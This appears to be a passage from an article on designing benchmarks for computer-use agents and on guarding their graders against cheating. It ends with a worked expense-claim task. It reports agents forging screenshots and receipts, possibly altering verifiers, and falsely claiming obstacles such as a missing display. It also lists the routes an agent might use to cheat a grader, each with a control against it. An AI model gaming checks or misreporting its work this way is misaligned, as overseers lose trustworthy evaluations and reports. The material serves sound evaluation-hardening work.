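Scripts award most of the points. A model judges only things that are hard to express in code, such as whether an email suits its context, and it answers yes-or-no questions instead of giving a general grade. Its decisions account for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any task. The team tested four models as judges on three intermediate states from each of 20 tasks. Their agreement with people ranged from 93.0% to 98.5%, and the benchmark uses the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the states came from agents' runs, with some added by hand, the test measures ordinary accuracy, and a judge could do worse against an agent that tries to fool it.

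Each task then goes through three kinds of tests. First, a coding agent writes unit tests, which are small programs that give the checker sample results and check its verdicts. These find programming mistakes, but if the task's author overlooked a valid solution, the unit tests may not cover it either. Next, two people complete the task independently. They can find unclear instructions and cases where the checker rejects correct work. Finally, several leading AI models attempt the task, and the team reads their trajectories for unexpected solutions and shortcuts.

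The team looks for false passes and false fails separately. If the task is to find the shortest walking route but the checker verifies only the places along the way, a driving route through the same places would pass. To find such gaps, people review the checks by hand and coding agents write tests that try to earn points by cheating. A false fail can occur when a checker rejects a correct answer because of its formatting. If there are a limited number of acceptable answers, the team makes the check more flexible. Otherwise, it makes the instruction more precise or removes the task.

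This procedure covers most of the problems that audits found in older benchmarks. But *OSWORLD 2.0* doesn't report how many faults each stage found or how many remained, so it is unclear which stages are worth the effort. Some faults did remain, such as the one that lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on the visa form.

### Checkers before tasks

In OpenComputer, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues adapted for their comparison of interfaces, an AI agent first builds a verifier for each of 33 applications. A verifier is a program with commands for inspecting the application's state, about 18 on average. It may query a browser through its debugging interface, LibreOffice through its scripting interface, or another program through its settings database.

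A language model then proposes tasks without seeing the list of commands, so that it doesn't suggest only tasks that are easy to check. If the verifier cannot yet check a proposed task, the system adds a command. This process produced 1,000 tasks with about seven checks each on average.

Inspecting an application's state catches errors that can be invisible in a screenshot. For example, if an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the sheet may still look right. In a test on 120 runs graded by people, the state-based verifiers agreed with the human grades on 113, while a model judge that used the trajectory and selected screenshots agreed on 95.

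*OpenComputer* also measured the effect of repairing the verifiers. An agent attempted 450 simple tasks, and both the verifier and a language model graded the final states. They disagreed on 159 tasks, and the verifier was at fault in 76 of these. An automatic process repaired 68 of the 76 within three rounds. On the 120 runs that people graded, the verifiers' agreement with the human grades rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

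About 17% of the trial tasks exposed a fault in these verifiers, which had already passed their own tests. This is strong evidence that unit tests are not enough and that designers should also try verifiers on real runs. The true share could be higher, because the process investigates only disagreements between the verifier and the language model, so it misses any mistake they both make.

The 94.1% figure is also weak evidence of resistance to cheating, because the graded runs were ordinary attempts. OpenComputer copies the verifier into the agent's virtual machine before the run and executes the checks there afterwards. The BenchJack audit found that patches often failed in this kind of setup. An agent that opened a terminal might be able to alter the verifier or the data it reads, and *OpenComputer* reports no test of this.

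The benchmark also leaves out 17 tasks that needed visual judgement, such as checking that an arrow in a diagram joins two boxes. This keeps the grading repeatable but removes some of the tasks that depend most on seeing the screen.

| | WeaveBench | OSWorld 2.0 | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 114 | 108 | 1,000 |
| Main authors | Experts in each field | Trained annotators | AI models |
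| Grader | A model that reads the trajectory | Mostly scripts | Scripts only |
| Right result by another interface | Can lose points if the task requires the screen | Earns points, but the paper reports bypasses separately | Earns points |

### Rules about tools

Designers can limit an agent's methods by writing a rule in the prompt, as Zhou and colleagues did, or by making other methods impossible. Writing a rule takes little effort and leaves the desktop unchanged, but someone has to check the trajectories to see whether the agent followed it.

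Technical limits are more reliable if they cover every route. If the designers remove the terminal from the desktop, the agent might find a scripting window inside an application. A stronger measure is to run the application under a different user account from the agent's tools and let only the application's account change the document. The agent can then edit the document through the application's windows, but a script running under the agent's account cannot overwrite the file.

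These technical limits take more work and may block legitimate methods, so they suit a test of screen use better than a test of general assistance. None of the three benchmarks compares them with prompts on the same tasks. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity experiment, the strictest prompt reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

### Credit for admitting failure

An agent has less incentive to forge evidence if it can get partial credit for admitting that it could not finish. WeaveBench reduces this incentive by letting an agent leave a note in place of a screenshot and lose only the points for that image.

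Whether honesty pays depends on how the benchmark combines scores. Let *h* be the score for honest but incomplete work, *v* the score for a forgery that the judge misses, and *p* the chance that the judge catches it and awards zero. On average, honesty earns more if

*h* > (1 − *p*)*v*.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.67 after leaving notes in place of three Wireshark screenshots. If a successful forgery would have scored 1 and a detected one 0, leaving the notes gave a higher expected score than forging the screenshots, as long as the judge caught more than a third of forgeries. But WeaveBench's main result is the share of runs that score at least 0.8, so a 0.67 counts the same as a zero, and forging gives a better chance of passing unless the judge catches every case. The agents didn't necessarily calculate this, but a developer who trained a model to raise its pass rate would be rewarding forgery over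 honesty.

Li and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, giving honest abstention its own score in future benchmarks. A benchmark could report the shares of runs that were completed, honestly reported as incomplete, and falsely reported. The grader would have to confirm that any obstacle the agent reported was real, because otherwise an agent could earn credit by giving up at once. In the KiCad task, for instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's notes cited a missing display, although one was available. Designers could make such claims easy to check by deliberately blocking a tool in some versions of a task.

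They also recommend requiring evidence of where a file came from, as well as checking that it exists. For a screenshot, the harness could keep a copy of every image it captures and compare the submitted file with those copies. This would catch a drawn picture without relying on a judge to spot it, but it would also reject real screenshots that the agent took through a shell command, unless the harness recorded those too.

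### Releases and leaderboards

When designers fix a loophole, scores can fall even though the agents haven't changed. OSWorld 2.0 handles this with fixed releases, each with a digital fingerprint of every task. The team publishes corrections in a new release and leaves the old one unchanged. Each run also records its release and whether it counts as an official result.

Fixed releases let readers see which loopholes were open when an agent earned its score, but don't close them. They also require researchers to rerun expensive agents after each correction to get comparable scores.

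Leaderboards can also separate agents with different tools. The official OSWorld-Verified results, as reproduced by Yutori, list each agent's step limit and number of runs, and whether it had the accessibility tree, a coding tool or several attempts per task. Six of the top ten entries have a coding tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% without one and 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that has one, both with 100 steps. The harnesses differ in other ways, so the coding tool may not account for the whole 9.4-point gap. Still, a reader who saw only the higher score could easily overestimate how well the model uses the screen.

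The columns show which tools an agent had but not how it used them. Adding the share of passing runs in which the agent changed files or settings through commands would make them more informative. The standard deviation of 0.0 beside most entries is uninformative, because a single run can't show how much a score varies. Nine of the top ten scores come from one run each. The other, 80.4% for Holo3-35B-A3B, is the average of two runs and has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

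### Designing an expense-claim task

In OSWorld 2.0's expense-claim task, a user who has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford wants the costs reimbursed. The agent has to read the employer's policy, find receipts in the mailbox, compare them with bank payments, look up the employee number in an old claim, and submit a new one. In a recorded run of 493 steps across five applications, the agent scored 0.76 after getting some details of the daily allowance wrong and leaving images out of the attachments.

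A designer who wants a shorter version would first decide what a pass should mean. In this design, a pass means that the agent can prepare a correct claim from scattered records and submit it through the same web pages an employee would use. The agent may use scripts to organise files on its own machine, because the task isn't meant to measure mouse skills, but it may not read or change the websites' internal data.

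The invented bank account shows payments of $900 for a flight, $700 for a hotel, $500 for registration, $45 for a taxi and $60 for a museum. The policy excludes private spending, so the museum doesn't count. While the agent is working, an email arrives saying the airline will refund $150. The mailbox has no taxi receipt, and the policy doesn't allow a claim without one. In version A, the user has the receipt and sends it when asked. In version B, the user has lost it, so the agent should leave the taxi out and say so.

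The correct total is 900 − 150 + 700 + 500 + 45 = $1,995 in version A and $1,950 in version B.

| What the agent does | Total in version A | Total in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | $1,995 | $1,950 |
| Misses the refund | $2,145 | $2,100 |
| Includes the museum | $2,055 | $2,010 |
| Copies every bank payment | $2,205 | $2,205 |
| Leaves out the taxi without asking | $1,950 | $1,950 |
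| Forges a taxi receipt | $1,995 | $1,995 |

Checking the total catches most of these mistakes but not all. An agent that forges the receipt gets the right total in version A, and an agent that never asks about the taxi gets it in version B. The designer therefore needs other controls.

| Route to a pass | Control | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer in a site's internal data | Send only what each page needs, and keep the authors' page on a separate network | More work for the site's developers |
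| Send the claim to an internal address | Accept a claim only after the session has opened every page of the form | An agent could imitate the page requests |
| Forge a receipt | Compare each upload with the original receipt | A re-saved copy may fail, so the instruction must ask for originals |
| Claim every bank payment | Check each item as well as the total | The policy must be clear about each payment |
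| Read everything once and ignore changes | Send the refund email when the agent saves its first item | The site must track the agent's progress |
| Guess about the taxi | Run both versions, and count a pass only if the agent gets both right | Twice as many runs |
| Find a published answer | Change the names and amounts each time, and block outside websites | A program must keep all the records consistent |
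| Alter the grader | Grade on another machine, using the sites' own records | The sites themselves must be secure |
| Do nothing | Award no points until the agent submits a claim | No credit for good preparation |

The control for internal addresses matters because the form shows policy notes that an employee must accept before submitting, and an agent that skips the form also skips this step. The last control is necessary because some conditions are true from the start. For example, the condition that the claim doesn't include the museum is met before the agent does anything.

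Scripts can check the claim's items, receipts and total, so the design doesn't need a model judge for the claim. In version B, the grader also has to confirm that the agent told the user about the missing taxi payment. A model could answer that as a yes-or-no question, or a script could check it if the form had a box for expenses without receipts.

Before releasing the task, the designer should have two people complete it, one of them by an unusual but legitimate method, and check that their correct expense claims pass. An agent that does nothing should get zero, and so should one that copies every bank payment into the claim and attaches no receipts. Ordinary partial credit would reward the second agent for including the hotel and registration. The designer could give zero to any claim without receipts, or let such claims earn partial credit and report full completion separately.

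Finally, a coding agent with access to all the source code should try to pass both versions dishonestly. The designer can then remove one control at a time and repeat the attack. If removing a control never allows the attacker to pass, that control may not be worth keeping, though one attacker's failure doesn't prove that the shortcut is closed. The same trials should include honest runs to measure how often each control rejects a correct claim.
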